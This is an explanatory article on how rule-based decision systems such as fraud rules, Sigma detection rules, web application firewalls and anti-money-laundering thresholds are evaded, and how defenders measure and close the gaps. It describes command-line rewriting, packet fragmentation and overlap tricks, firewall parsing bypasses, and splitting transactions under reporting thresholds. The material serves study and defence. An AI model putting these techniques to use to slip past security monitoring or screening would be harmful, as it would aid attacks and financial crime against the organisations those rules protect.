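# Evasion of Rule-Based Decision Systems

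## What a rule-based decision system is and how it can be evaded

A rule-based decision system decides cases by conditions and weights that people have set. Banks use such systems to hold suspicious payments, firewalls use them to block requests, and licensing offices use them to reject applications. The people who write the rules try to describe in advance the conduct they want to catch, in terms that a computer or a clerk can check, but the description seldom fits that conduct exactly. Evasion happens when someone who knows or guesses where the description falls short gets the result the rule was meant to prevent without triggering the rule. The evader doesn't have to break into the system or tamper with it, and the rule still runs as written.

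In a rule-based decision system, a person chooses every decision boundary. Much of the research on fooling automated decisions instead concerns learned classifiers, such as most spam filters, which get their boundaries from fitting a model to example data.

In an invented shop, the till flags a refund for the manager when the product is a phone, the amount is above 100 and the customer has no receipt, unless the customer belongs to the loyalty scheme. The till checks receipt numbers against its own sales, so a forged receipt counts as no receipt. The owner worries about paying out more than 100 for a phone with no proof that the shop sold it. The owner exempted members because the scheme keeps a list of their purchases, which is usually proof enough.

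### From input to action

Before a system can test a case, it has to read it and put it in a standard form. If one clerk types "Phone" and another types "PHONE" with a stray space, the till's software turns both into "phone". Security software does the same with computer logs, where every product uses its own field names. *Rules*, a page on rule-writing in the manual for the open-source security monitoring platform Wazuh, describes rules that apply to "normalized" events, whose field names all come from one common list. Wazuh rejects a rule that mentions a field outside the list, because the rule would look active but never match. Later tests can't use any information lost during this standardization.

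Each condition is a single test on one property of the case. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, write a condition as a field, an operator and a value. They study detection rules, the hand-written patterns that raise an alert when a computer log record matches them, but the notation also fits the shop's conditions: (product, contains, "phone"), (amount, greater than, 100) and (receipt, equals, none). A fourth condition, (transaction, equals, refund), is easy to overlook. All four test what is in the record, so an item recorded as "headphones" meets the product condition and one recorded as "handset" does not.

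The system then combines the results. AND requires every condition to hold, OR requires at least one, and NOT reverses a result. Some rules have an IF–THEN form instead. *SAT-BO* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025), a paper from the payment company Ant Group and two Chinese universities, gives the example of a bank where a customer at level "vip2" may transfer up to 5,000 dollars at a time: IF the user is vip2 THEN the amount must be at most 5,000. A transfer can pass this rule, fail it, or not trigger it because the user is at another level, and one failure is enough to stop the transfer. A transfer fails the rule exactly when "user is vip2" holds AND "amount at most 5,000" does NOT, so the same rule can be written without IF–THEN.

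Other systems add up points. Core Rule Set's *Anomaly Scoring* describes how this works in a widely used set of rules for web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites. Each matching rule adds 5, 4, 3 or 2 points depending on its severity, and by default the firewall blocks a request whose total reaches 5. One "critical" match (5) is therefore enough to block a request, as is a "warning" (3) plus a "notice" (2), but two notices alone total only 4 and are not enough.

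An exception, which security texts call an exclusion, is a clause that stops a rule from firing in named circumstances. Wazuh's manual gives the pattern "selection and not filter" as the standard way to reduce false alarms, which are cases that a rule flags but its author didn't want to catch. The shop's loyalty clause has this form.

The action comes last. A firewall refuses the request, while the shop's till only calls the manager over. Core Rule Set separates detection from action, so a matching rule only adds its points to a total. Once all the rules for that stage have run, a separate step compares the total with the threshold.

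### Why such systems remain in use

*Facade* (2024), a paper on detecting insider threats, says that explicit rules that engineers have tuned to specific known behaviour have excellent precision (few of the alerts are false) and excellent recall (few instances slip by). This holds only for the behaviour the engineers had in mind, and the paper calls it near-impossible to keep rules up to date across everything an attacker might do.

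An alert from a rule also comes with its own explanation. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, studied the systems that companies use to collect their security logs and scan them for signs of attack. The main reasons they list for relying on rules there include ease of operation and alerts that name and describe the attack, so the analyst knows where to start. Luo and colleagues report that rules remain the main approach in the payment company's live systems because they run faster than learned models and people can read them. Long and Evans say rules have survived partly because the people who write them can adjust them one condition at a time.

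A learned classifier needs examples, while a rule needs only somebody who can state what to look for. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper, describes labelled attack data as very scarce and machine-learning skills as rare among security engineers. It cites an earlier study in which only 10% of the participating security operations centres used AI or machine learning for monitoring, though that share has probably risen since.

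Momeni and colleagues and the Facade team were both proposing learned systems, so they had little reason to overstate the value of rules, but both kept them. In the Google design, deliberately loose rules first filter a stream that often reaches 250 billion log events a day, and a learned classifier then sorts what remains. Banks seem to be moving toward a similar combination. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, holds that rules remain useful for well-defined risks and that learned models should work beside them, according to RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring*.

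### Target conduct, gaps and evasion

The target conduct is the conduct that a rule's author wants to catch. T is the set of all cases of it, and R is the set of cases that the rule actually catches. Evasion is possible only if the two sets differ. In practice, R includes some cases outside T, which are false alarms, such as the shop's expensive headphones. The rule as written also misses some cases in T, and these make up the gap, T minus R.

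Luo and colleagues use "vulnerability" for a member of this set, a transaction that breaks a business principle but is allowed by the rules, whether or not any customer notices the gap. Their bank has three levels of customer, and the lowest, vip3, may transfer no more than 1,000 dollars. The experts wrote rules for the other two levels but none for vip3, so a vip3 customer can send 10,000 dollars without triggering any rule.

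Evasion starts from a case x that the rule would catch, so x is in both T and R. The adversary changes x into x' in such a way that

- x' still brings the benefit, or enough of it to be worth the trouble,
- x' is still in T, and
- x' is not in R.

Without the middle requirement, ordinary compliance would count as evasion. A customer who goes home and finds the genuine receipt also gets the money without being flagged, but the shop now has its proof of sale, as the owner wanted, and the case is no longer in T.

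Suppose a customer wants a refund of 180 for a phone and has no receipt. The shop's rule has four gaps. The shop and the costs in the table are invented, and the costs count time and inconvenience as money.

| What the customer does | Why no flag appears | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a refund on a "handset" | The product field does not contain "phone" | 1 |
| Joins the loyalty scheme at the counter, then asks for the refund | The exception applies | 3 |
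| Takes two part-refunds of 90 on different days | Neither amount is above 100 | 5 |
| Exchanges the phone for a coat, then returns the coat for cash | An exchange is not a refund, and a coat is not a phone | 8 |

Each time, the customer gets 180 for a phone of unknown origin. Splitting the refund works because the owner cares about the total, but the till checks each refund separately. Many detection rules have the same limit. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, point out that rules in Sigma, a common format for detection rules, apply to each log record separately and carry nothing over to the next. A single case in T can therefore be spread over several records, none of which is in R. Joining the scheme works because the condition only tests for membership. The owner had in mind members with a purchase on file, and somebody who joined two minutes ago has none.

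A loophole is a gap that a rule's wording permits, contrary to the rule's purpose. The loyalty clause is a clear example because it explicitly exempts all members. A customer who passes the phone off as a radio also exploits the gap, but does so through a false record, which the wording does not permit.

People can end up in a gap in a rule without trying. Uetz and colleagues, who found ways round almost half of the detection rules they examined, distinguish purposeful evasion, where the attacker expects a certain rule and works around it, from incidental evasion, where the attacker happens to use a variant the rule does not cover. They then use one term for both, which makes sense for a defender, who misses the attack either way. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because keeping a rule secret may hinder a deliberate evader but does nothing about a customer who has always said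 "handset". From here on, "evasion" means the deliberate kind unless the text says otherwise.

Whether an evasion is lawful is a separate question. In tax, "avoidance" usually means arranging one's affairs within the law so that a charge does not apply, while "evasion" means breaking the law, typically by hiding income or misstating facts. The definition with x and x' covers both, because it depends only on where the new case lies and what outcome it brings. Anyone may sign up for a loyalty card, but telling the clerk that a phone is a radio is lying for money and may well be fraud. Both customers have moved from R into T minus R, and a system that tests only the record cannot distinguish between them.

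### What security standards count as evasion

Texts on AI security also use the word "evasion", but they disagree on which systems it applies to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this taxonomy, an evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the input stays similar to the original but the model's prediction changes to what the attacker wants. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves more traditional attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. It therefore excludes the shop's till and any bank's list of hand-written payment rules.

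HITRUST, a certification body for information security, uses a broader definition of AI. Its AI security certification is open to rule-based AI, which it describes as human expertise in the form of if–then rules. Its examples include anti-money-laundering systems, calculators for prescription doses and an expert system that advises a loan officer. Its entry on evasion lists rule-based and heuristic models alongside predictive machine learning. However, a rule-based system must meet only 27 AI requirements, compared with 36 for a predictive model and 41 for a generative one. OWASP, the software security foundation, also counts heuristic systems as AI in its AI security guide.

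A bank with hand-written monitoring rules will find evasion of such rules covered in HITRUST's list of threats but not in NIST's taxonomy.

### What evasion costs

A gap matters more when it is cheap to reach. The evasion cost of a rule, for a given starting case, is the least effort, money or lost benefit needed to move that case into a gap:

C(R) = the minimum of cost(x → x') over all x' in T minus R.

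If the adversary cannot reach any such x', the cost is infinite. This cost is a minimum, since an adversary who does not know the rule may face a higher one through failed attempts or a less efficient route. C(A) denotes the cost when A is the only condition. The cost of a combined rule depends on how its conditions are combined.

Suppose a rule fires on A AND B. A case escapes if A is false or B is false, so the gap is everything in T where A fails together with everything in T where B fails. The cheapest point in two pooled sets is the cheaper of their two cheapest points:

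C(A AND B) = min(C(A), C(B)).

This result requires no assumption about the conditions. It means that a rule with many conditions is only as hard to evade as its weakest one. The shop's receipt condition is impossible to beat, because forged receipts fail and a genuine one takes the case out of T. Its cost is therefore infinite, but that doesn't make the rule any harder to evade while the word "handset" has a cost of 1.

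With A OR B the adversary has to make both conditions false at once. Whatever change achieves that also defeats A alone and B alone, so it cannot cost less than the dearer of the two:

C(A OR B) ≥ max(C(A), C(B)).

The cost equals that maximum when one change evades both rules, as when both match the same product name. The cost is at most C(A) + C(B), but only if the changes are independent, meaning that the adversary can make both, neither undoes the other, the result is still in T, and the costs add. Often they are not independent. Suppose the shop also flagged any second refund on the same item. Splitting the 180 would avoid the amount condition but trigger the new one, so the customer would need another change, which may cost more than the sum or may not exist.

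Points scores lie between AND and OR. If a request has s points and the firewall blocks at t, the adversary must remove matches worth more than s − t points, and will choose the set that takes the least effort to remove. At Core Rule Set's default threshold of 5, a request with one warning and one notice has exactly 5 points, so removing either match is enough, as with AND. A request with two critical matches has 10, so both must be removed, as with OR. The number of rules that cover an attack makes a large difference. According to Core Rule Set, more than 50 rules cover SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web request), and a real SQL injection attack easily collects 15 or 20 points, whereas a rare protocol attack may match one rule and collect 5. An operator who raises the threshold to 7 to reduce false alarms lets that rare attack through unchanged.

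That leaves exceptions. A rule of the form "A and not E" misses a case if A is false or if E is true. Write Q(E) for the cost of qualifying for the exception while staying in T. Then

C(A and not E) = min(C(A), Q(E)).

Each further exception adds a term to the minimum, which can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. So a new exception never makes a rule harder to evade, however sensible it is on other grounds. It does no harm if no target conduct can qualify for it. For example, Q(E) would be infinite if the owner had exempted only members whose account shows the purchase of that phone.

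In practice, some exceptions are much harder to satisfy than others. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied exceptions that depend on a file's path and found that an ordinary program with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of them just by choosing a filename. Another 33.0% named a protected location, so the attacker would first need permission to write there. In the formula, Q(E) is close to zero for most of these exceptions and substantial for about a third. The same study also found that exceptions are added to public detection rules far faster than maintainers remove them.

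An exception can do damage that nobody notices at the time. In the shop example, the easiest way round the rule was to say "handset", which had an evasion cost of 1 both before and after the owner exempted loyalty members. A check on the day of the change would therefore have found no harm. Suppose the owner then closes the "handset" gap by having the till read the barcode instead of the typed name. The evasion cost rises to 3, because joining the loyalty scheme still gets round the rule, whereas without the exception it would have risen to 5.

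## Rewriting conduct so that a pattern no longer matches

The easiest way around the shop's refund rule was to call the phone a handset. The rule described one form of the conduct, but another form had the same effect. Detection rules are especially vulnerable to this because many of them search for a piece of text, and most programs accept several spellings of the same instruction.

### Five kinds of rewriting

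Uetz and colleagues sorted the rewritings they found into five kinds. To illustrate these, suppose that clerks in the invented shop type commands into the till, which copies each one to a log. Head office uses a detection rule to find cash refunds on phones by searching the log for the text `refund phone /cash`. Every command in the table pays out the same cash, but none contains that text.

| Kind of change | What the clerk types | Why the till does the same thing |
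|---|---|---|
| Insertion | `refund "phone" /cash` | It ignores quotation marks |
| Substitution | `refund phone -cash` | A hyphen works as well as a slash |
| Omission | `refund phone /c` | One letter is enough to identify the option |
| Reordering | `refund /cash phone` | The order after "refund" makes no difference |
| Recoding | `refund %70hone /cash` | %70 is a standard code for the letter p |

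The clerk loses nothing by any of these changes, so the evasion cost is close to zero. The log is also accurate each time, and a person reading it would recognize the refund. Uetz and colleagues say that in real cases, too, an analyst who looks at the log record can often spot the evasion quickly. But nobody looks, because no alert appears.

### How many public rules have such gaps

Uetz and colleagues tested this on the public Sigma repository as of 4 February 2021. They took all 292 rules for Windows process creation, which made up 41% of the repository. These rules check the record that Windows writes whenever a program starts, and 45% of their search expressions apply to the command line, meaning the program's name and the options that follow it. The researchers assumed that an attacker who can start a program can also choose how to write its options.

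For each rule, the researchers read the rule and any threat reports it cited, and carried out the described action on a Windows 10 machine. They used scripts to check whether the rule matched the resulting record. If it did, they looked for a command line that performed the same action without a match, and made sure the new version did not trigger another Sigma rule. For every evadable rule, they built at least three matching and three evading events, for a total of 461 matching and 512 evading events.

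| Result | Rules | Share of 292 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evadable | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evadable | 19 | 7% |
| Possibly evadable, not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Broken | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found (the remainder) | 100 | 34% |

A partly evadable rule has several alternatives joined by OR, and the researchers evaded at least one of them but not all. Most unconfirmed cases remained so because the researchers could not obtain the software, which was usually malware, or because a conclusive analysis would have taken too long. The broken rules failed to detect what they were meant to detect even when nobody rewrote anything, so an attacker could evade them by accident. The researchers sent corrections for the broken rules that the Sigma community had not already fixed or removed, which led to four repairs.

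The confirmed share is therefore 129 of 292, or 44%. It would be 62% if all the unconfirmed rules turned out to be evadable. The 100 remaining rules might also be evadable, since people searching by hand can miss a variant. The researchers' task was also harder than an attacker's, because they required exactly the same action, whereas an attacker may settle for a similar one.

The 44% can't be generalized to all detection rules, though. Command lines are easy to vary, and Uetz and colleagues describe this rule type as highly prone to evasion. For three other types (web requests, changes to Windows settings, and scripts), they built only three evasions each, which is enough to show that gaps exist but not how common they are. The analysis is also old. The repository held 707 rules at the time, and they put it at about 3,000 when they presented the work in August 2024.

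The study is also limited because the researchers wrote every variant themselves. They could find no reliable data on how often attackers evade such rules in practice. Their study measures how much opportunity the rules leave for evasion, and an attacker who never thinks about detection rules may not use it.

### When two programs read the same input differently

In the till example the pattern was too narrow. Evasion can also be possible when the pattern is perfect, if the rule system and the system it protects extract different text from the same input. Let m(x) be what the rule system reads in an input x, and e(x) what the protected system reads. The rule tests m(x) but the harm depends on e(x), so wherever the two differ, an adversary can try to put the target conduct into e(x) and something innocent into m(x). Security researchers call this mismatch a semantic gap, and *Trust Boundary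 Semantic Gaps* (2026) traces the idea through work on virtual machines, web applications and network protocols.

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, analyzed the problem for network intrusion detection systems, which search a copy of a network's traffic for signs of attack. Traffic travels in small packets that both the receiving computer and the detection system must reassemble, and the two may get different results.

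Suppose a sender mails the word PHONE, one letter per card, past a guard who copies each card. The sender adds an X card with too little postage to travel beyond the guard, so the guard reads PHXONE and the recipient reads PHONE. Ptacek and Newsham call this "insertion", because the monitor accepts something that the end system never takes in. In "evasion", the guard rejects a smudged O that the recipient accepts, and so reads PHNE. Ptacek and Newsham use both terms more narrowly than Uetz and colleagues do.

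Making the monitor stricter helps evasion, because it then discards packets that some computers accept, while making it more lenient helps insertion, because it then accepts packets that some computers discard. The monitor has to be exactly as strict as each machine behind it, and those machines handle the same packets differently. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and had different contents, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux let newer data overwrite it in some positions. The monitor may also lack information that isn't in the packet, such as the length of the route, which determines whether the packet will expire before it reaches its destination.

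Ptacek and Newsham tried this on four popular products. All four raised an alert when the text of a known web attack arrived in one piece, and when it arrived in order, one character at a time. When the researchers split the packets into fragments, which is a normal feature of the internet protocol, none of the products raised an alert in any test. One product reassembled fragments in a separate test but still could not find the pattern in a longer stream that arrived in fragments.

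Some of these faults were simple to fix, but the problem with overlapping data remains. In *Overlapping data in network protocols*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) compared three widely used monitors, Suricata, Snort and Zeek, with current operating systems and found that each monitor still reassembled some overlaps differently from the machines it was supposed to protect. Suricata and Snort let an operator choose a reassembly policy for each machine, which is a sensible answer to the 1998 problem. However, the policies are based on studies of operating systems published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they treat some overlaps.

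### The same problem in web firewalls

By 2012 the idea had reached web application firewalls. The abstract of that year's Black Hat talk *Confessions of a WAF Developer* describes how a firewall can end up with a different request from the one the application receives. The technique works with any class of attack because it operates before the firewall applies its rules.

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such differences are. A web request can carry its content in several formats, each with its own syntax for marking where a field begins and ends. The researchers put a simple attack text, which every firewall blocked in its ordinary form, into three of these formats and altered only the parts of the request around it. They sent 373,670 requests through five well-known firewalls to applications built with popular web frameworks.

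The researchers counted a request as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the application then recovered the attack text intact. Most firewalls let through malformed requests that they cannot read, and many of these are useless to an attacker because no application can read them either. The researchers estimate that without the second condition, they could have wrongly counted more than half of the altered requests as successes.

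They found 1,207 unique bypasses, counting each pairing of a firewall and a framework separately. These bypasses fall into only 24 classes. According to the abstract, there were bypasses across all five firewalls, but the detailed results show none for Amazon's. The other four were vulnerable in their default settings, and their vendors or maintainers acknowledged the reports. Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set with one that fixes the problem.

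An attacker can often choose the format, too. Akhavani and colleagues collected 100 password-reset pages from popular websites and had to drop about half. More than 90% of the remaining sites accepted a format other than the one their own page used, so a site may be exposed to a badly handled format even if it never uses that format itself. *Break the Wall from Bottom*, an earlier talk at Black Hat (2024), describes an automated search for parsing differences across a larger set of 14 firewalls and 20 web frameworks.

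### Whether listing more variants solves the problem

Head office could add every line in the table to its rule, which would help somewhat. Adding an alternative with OR never makes a rule easier to evade, and it also catches clerks who type a hyphen without meaning to hide anything.

The list grows quickly, however, because the changes combine. The till accepts two option marks, two lengths of the option and two word orders, and each of the five letters in "phone" can be plain or coded. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2⁵ = 256 spellings, not counting those with added quotation marks. If the till also ignores extra spaces, the number of spellings is unlimited.

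Knowing which spellings are equivalent is harder than covering a large number of them, since a single search expression can allow for any number of spaces. The till's software determines which spellings are equivalent, and the rule writer may not know them all. An update can also add new ones. According to Uetz and colleagues, real rules commonly miss variants because the rule writer worked from one concrete attack and did not foresee the others, or because a pattern that covered them all would be too complex or too slow to run. They conclude that repairing the affected rules to catch every variant is practically impossible.

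A monitor can resolve every overlap between two pieces of packet data as the receiving system does and still differ from it on three. Aubard and colleagues used a standard algebra of intervals to show that two pieces can overlap in exactly nine ways, so a tester can check them all. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) extended the tests to three pieces. In one test setting, Suricata and Snort agreed with recent versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD on every two-piece case. On some three-piece cases, Suricata disagreed with all three systems, and Snort disagreed with Debian and OpenBSD. Developers therefore can't handle three pieces by simply applying the two-piece answers twice.

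Long lists of patterns catch a lot. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested Core Rule Set at its default level with 901 SQL injection inputs from a commercial scanner. The firewall missed 109, about 12%. An attacker targeting these particular rules would presumably get more inputs past them than a scanner would.

### Standardizing the input first

A system can convert all the spellings to one standard form instead of listing them. If the shop's software removes quotation marks, decodes letters, writes options out in full and sorts the words before applying the rule, all 256 spellings become the same line. The rule then needs only one pattern, written in that form.

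Converting inputs to a common form before matching works only if it merges exactly those inputs that the till treats alike. Merging too few lets some variants escape the pattern, while merging too many makes harmless conduct match it. For example, if `/c` means cash and `/C` means store credit, converting everything to lower case would flag every store credit refund on a phone.

Some of the five kinds of change are easier to undo than others. Removing ignored characters and disregarding word order where it has no effect take little knowledge of the program. AMIDES, the detector that Uetz and colleagues propose, does both. Recognizing that two differently named options do the same thing requires a table of synonyms for each program, which someone has to keep up to date.

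*Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much standardizing input helps. The detector in that paper is a learned classifier, but it standardizes its input before classifying it, as a rule system would. It caught 99.74% of 2,291 malicious database queries. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case made no difference, and neither did changing the spacing, because standardization removes both kinds of variation. Inserted comments, which a database ignores but standardization keeps, lowered detection to 96.38%, raising the number of missed queries from about 6 to about 83.

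Standardizing only the monitor's copy of the traffic changes m(x) but does not resolve parsing differences, because the protected computer still receives the original x. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a "normalizer" that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it before it reaches either the monitor or the computer. For example, if two packets carry different contents for the same position, the normalizer can replace the second version with the first, so that the monitor and the computer read the same text. The researchers examined the protocols systematically and found more than 70 such corrections.

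They also considered having the monitor follow every possible reading at once. This works when there are only a few readings, however much traffic arrives. But if each of four positions has two candidate letters, there are 16 possible words. Each further ambiguous position doubles that number, so an attacker could exhaust the monitor's memory with a short stream of packets.

Normalizing also has drawbacks. To make sure packets reach their destination, the normalizer can raise their hop limit, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on packets expiring along the way. The normalizer also has to store incomplete data, so an attacker can try to fill its memory. If it protects itself by dropping connections, it may drop legitimate ones. Handley and colleagues also found one ambiguity that normalizing cannot remove in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic.

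Akhavani and colleagues applied the same idea to web requests. Their tool accepts only content that follows the current standard, rewrites it in a uniform way, and rejects the rest. In a test with 63 of their bypasses, the tool rejected 55 and rewrote 8, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8. The tool also accepted every request in a set of valid examples from three software projects. These results are good, but the tool handles only one of the three formats, and the test didn't include the bypasses for the other two, which make up 856 of the 1,207. Strictness may also cause more problems in practice than the test on valid examples suggests. The researchers acknowledge that vendors have to consider compatibility and the needs of particular customers, some of whom may depend on software that doesn't follow the standard.

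### Broader patterns and false alarms

Head office could also shorten its pattern to `refund`. That would catch all five lines in the table, along with every other refund the shop makes.

In a large network, even a slightly overbroad rule can raise many false alarms. Uetz and colleagues collected about 155 million program starts from one organization in four weeks and found no attacks among them. A single rule that wrongly matched one in every 100,000 would have raised about 1,550 false alarms, or 55 a day. They expect the same problem with proposals to generate looser versions of existing rules automatically, because the new rules would not be adjusted to what is normal in a particular network. Core Rule Set's default level, which missed the 109 inputs, likewise gives up some detection to limit false alarms.

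Flagging anything that looks like attempted evasion has a similar problem. Handley and colleagues point out that ordinary traffic contains a fair amount of very strange but harmless material, including overlapping fragments with inconsistent contents. An alert about such material is also less useful than a normal one, because it shows only that some attack may be under way, not which one.

Broad patterns are easier to tolerate when nobody has to respond to every match. The Sigma project keeps a separate class of "threat hunting" rules, which are wider in scope and give analysts a starting point for a search. These analysts expect to discard most of the matches, but staff who answer alerts all day can't work that way.

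## Staying just under a numerical threshold

An adversary has to search for a spelling that a text pattern misses, but a published numerical threshold shows which values will avoid the rule. When a customer returns a phone without a receipt, the shop's till requires a manager's approval for a refund of 101 but pays out 100 immediately. The customer can avoid the manager by accepting 1 less.

The size of that jump determines how many people adjust. Suppose customers consider facing the manager as bad as losing 15. A customer whose phone is worth v ends up with v − 15 by claiming the full amount, or 100 by claiming 100, so claiming 100 is better when v is between 100 and 115. Refunds that would have been spread over that range therefore pile up at 100. If the manager instead checked a share of refunds that rose slowly with the amount, claiming 1 less would gain a customer almost nothing, and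 customers would have no particular reason to cluster at one value.

### Shrinking, splitting and shifting

A customer who wants 180 for a phone can get under the threshold in three ways.

- **Shrink the amount.** The customer asks for 100 and loses 80. The loss grows with the distance from the threshold, so shrinking mainly suits people who are already close to it.
- **Split it.** Two part-refunds of 90 bring in the whole 180. The earlier example put the trouble of doing this at 5, which makes shrinking the cheaper choice only for phones worth less than 105. Larger sums need more pieces: a refund of 950 would take ten.
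- **Shift value to something the rule doesn't measure.** If the till's amount field records only cash, the customer can take 100 in cash and 80 in gift vouchers. The cost is however much less the vouchers are worth to the customer than cash.

Splitting and shifting are evasion whatever the threshold is for, since the shop still loses 180. Whether shrinking is evasion depends on why the owner chose 100. If the owner minds only losses above 100, a customer who settles for 100 has complied, and the case is no longer target conduct. But the owner may have chosen 100 as a rough sign that a phone is worth stealing. In that case, refunding 100 for a stolen phone is still target conduct, and the rule misses it. Many thresholds are rough signs of this kind, including the ones for money laundering and AI chips discussed below.

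### Bunching estimation

A single refund of 98 does not prove evasion, because some phones are worth 98. An unusually large number of refunds between 90 and 100 is better evidence. An excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching. Nershi recounts in *How strong are international standards in practice?* (2025) that economists have traditionally measured bunching in administrative records such as tax returns. Reported incomes cluster below the points where tax rates rise, particularly among self-employed people, who have more control over the income they report.

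Nobody can observe how many refunds there would have been without the threshold. Bunching estimation infers that number from the refunds further from the threshold. Suppose the owner counts a year's phone refunds without receipts, grouping them by amount into bins of width 10. Each bin includes its upper limit, so a refund of exactly 100 falls in the 90–100 bin.

| Refund | Observed | Expected | Difference |
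|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 60–70 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 70–80 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 80–90 | 58 | 48 | 10 |
| 90–100 | 84 | 44 | 40 |
| 100–110 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 110–120 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 120–130 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 130–140 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 140–150 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Set aside the bins where bunching may have occurred, here 80–90 and 90–100. Otherwise the bunching itself would raise the estimate of what is normal.
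2. Fit a smooth curve to the other bins. In this example they lie on a straight line that falls by 4 per bin. Real data usually need a polynomial.
3. Read the expected counts for the missing bins off the curve. They are 48 and 44.
4. Add up observed minus expected over those bins. The excess is B = 10 + 40 = 50 refunds.
5. Divide by the average expected count per bin, which is 46. This gives b = 50/46, or about 1.09.

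The last figure, b, means that the excess refunds would fill 1.09 ordinary bins, not that there were 1.09 times as many refunds as expected. The two bins set aside should have held 92 refunds but held 142, which is 54% more. Dividing b by the number of bins set aside gives that percentage.

To estimate how much of the result could be due to chance, the analyst draws at random from the fit's errors, adds them to the curve and repeats the whole calculation, typically 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

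Each customer who splits 180 in half adds two refunds, so an excess of 50 refunds may come from fewer than 50 customers. The estimate also depends on the fitted line. If 20 of the extra refunds came from people who would otherwise have claimed between 100 and 110, that bin would hold 20 refunds instead of 40. The fitted line would then be lower, and the estimated excess would rise from 50 to about 55.

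A bigger risk is that something other than the rule causes the cluster just under the threshold. If the shop sells many phones at 99, refunds will cluster there even without the rule. A common check is to repeat the calculation at "placebo" thresholds, similar numbers that no rule uses.

### Cryptocurrency trades below 1,000 dollars

Nershi used this method on cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade coins such as Bitcoin for ordinary money. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, called for exchanges to check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more, and to keep a record that the police can use later.

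The data cover 150 million trades on 66 exchanges in 12 countries, from 1 July to 3 September 2020. Nershi took them from the exchanges' own data feeds, since many exchanges inflate the volumes they report to comparison sites. The main analysis excluded currency pairs with little trading, which left 45 pairs on 22 exchanges.

Countries had responded to the standard differently. Japan and EU countries required screening only at or above the threshold (100,000 yen in Japan). Australia and the United States required exchanges to screen every customer, and Turkey had no such rules in force yet. If customers were dodging the check, bunching should appear below the threshold only in Japan and the EU countries. Nershi looked for bunching in the 100 dollars or euros below 1,000 and below placebo thresholds of 500 and 1,500.

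| Exchanges | Bunching below 1,000 | Below 500 (placebo) | Below 1,500 (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen from 1,000 up | Yes, except Ethereum–yen | Only Ethereum–yen | Only Ethereum–yen |
| Screen everyone | No | Only Bitcoin–dollar | No |
| No screening rules | No | Bitcoin–dollar and Ethereum–dollar | No |

The results below 1,000 fit the prediction well. The results below 500 fit it less well, because they show bunching even on exchanges where customers had no screening threshold to avoid. Nershi attributes this to the larger number of small trades on those exchanges, which may be right. But the bunching also shows that the method can detect an excess that no rule caused, so the comparison between countries is stronger evidence than any single estimate.

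On the exchanges with a threshold, most values of b were between 2 and 3, and Bitcoin–yen reached 8. Nershi describes these as two to eight times more trades than expected, but b measures the excess as a multiple of the trades expected in one 10-dollar bin, and the range below the threshold contains ten bins. That range therefore had about 20% to 30% more trades than expected, and 80% more for Bitcoin–yen. Individual exchanges varied a lot. Coinmetro in Estonia had a b of 58.8, which is nearly seven times the expected number of trades, while Binance's US exchange, which screened everyone, had a b of 0.04.

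The estimate of bunching could be too high or too low. The fit included the trades just above 1,000, where avoidance would leave a dip, and this tends to exaggerate the bunching. But many people trade exactly 1,000 because it is a round number, which raises the fitted curve and hides some of the bunching. On the exchanges that screened everyone, this rounding was strong enough to leave fewer Ethereum trades than expected just below 1,000.

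Screening is free for the customer and happens only once, so saving money is not an obvious motive. Nershi points to criminals' wish to escape the police, but people who dislike sending identity documents to a cryptocurrency exchange would produce the same pattern. Bunching shows that people as a group avoided the threshold, but not which trades were adjusted or why. Splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank's report is a crime in the United States, but a count of extra trades would not establish that anyone had done so.

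### A threshold introduced partway through

A before-and-after test gives a more direct view of cause. On 10 July 2020, nine days after the data begin, the British Virgin Islands told exchanges to start screening at 1,000 dollars. Nershi compared the change on exchanges there with the change over the same period on unregulated exchanges:

effect = (after − before, British Virgin Islands) − (after − before, unregulated).

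The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin. The outcome was each 10-dollar bin's share of the daily trades in the 500-dollar range around the threshold. That range has 50 bins, so an average bin holds 2% of the trades. Relative to the unregulated exchanges, the share in the bin just below 1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points for Bitcoin and 3.4 for Ethereum. Over the nearest five bins, the average rise per bin was 1.8 points for Bitcoin and 1.1 for Ethereum. There was no comparable rise just below 500 or 1,500.

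The effects are large, and the clean placebo results make round numbers an unlikely explanation. Still, the test involved only two exchanges in the British Virgin Islands, and nine days is too short to show that both groups had been following the same trend. Nershi doesn't know when the exchanges began screening. Bitcoin trades there were already bunching below 1,000 before the announcement, possibly because customers expected the announcement. Nershi therefore treats the result as supporting rather than definitive evidence.

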